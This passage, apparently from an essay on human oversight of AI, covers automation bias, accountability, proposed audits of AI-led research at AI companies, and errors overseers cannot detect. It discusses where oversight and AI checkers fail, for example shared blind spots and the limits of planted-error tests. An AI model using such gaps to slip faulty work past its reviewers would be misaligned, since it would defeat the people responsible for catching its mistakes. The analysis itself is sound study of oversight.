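Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight fail because people can't do the job the rules give them. He also argued that these rules can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, since someone is supposedly watching it. The model supports the first point when checks take a lot of effort or rarely catch anything. It predicts better oversight when checks are easy and informative, as they were for the Swedish radiologists. Green's second point applies even when overseers are conscientious, because an organisation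 may use an AI for riskier work on the assumption that they will catch its mistakes.

Making overseers accountable seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1996, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But an accountable overseer needs enough time. Suppose Omar has an hour a day for checking, each form takes four minutes, and Marta gives him 100 forms. He can check 15. If she holds him liable for mistakes in the other 85, she punishes him without preventing them. Marta should bear at least part of the loss, because she decides how many forms he gets and could hire a second checker.

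Audits are another way to keep overseers from approving what they haven't read. Bodkin and colleagues propose them for AI companies, where AI now does much of the research. They report that by August 2026 AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the results. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

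Under the proposal, independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work on it, and on any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would have more serious consequences, such as withdrawing releases already made. Auditors would examine only a sample. As with Marta's checks on her supplier, that could be enough, as long as people can't predict what the auditors will choose.

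Nobody knows yet how well such audits would work. Someone who doesn't understand a script can still see that it produced the wrong spreadsheet, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. A researcher could also explain a design perfectly and still have missed the fault in it, so audits of understanding would work best alongside tests of the output, especially for faults that don't show up in ordinary use.

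### Errors that an overseer can't detect

All these predictions assume that the overseer could find an error given enough time, but sometimes she can't. When *d* is close to zero, checking prevents almost no errors, however serious they would be. A manager who can't read code could spend a week on an AI-written program and still miss the security hole in it. Making her more accountable would only make her more anxious or lead her to refuse the program.

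Overseers may meet this problem more often as AI improves. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people well before its difficulty does, and evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied gives that view some support. But volume is easier to solve than difficulty, since an organisation can hire more reviewers or produce less.

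It can sometimes raise *d* as well. The manager could hire a security expert, run the program against simulated attacks, or have another AI look for vulnerabilities. But an AI checker may overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, and testing it with planted errors can't show how often it misses a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to plant.

If nothing raises *d*, the organisation can limit the loss by doing the task without AI or by keeping the AI's actions easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its agents take for business customers and other developers are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). An overseer who can't spot a bad change in advance may be able to undo it later, if somebody notices the damage in time and traces it to the AI.

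For some questions, nobody may ever know whether the AI was wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask an AI about life choices, creative decisions or ethics, which have no clear standard for a correct answer. If a chatbot persuades someone to turn down a job abroad, she will never find out how the job would have gone, even if she thinks about the advice for months.
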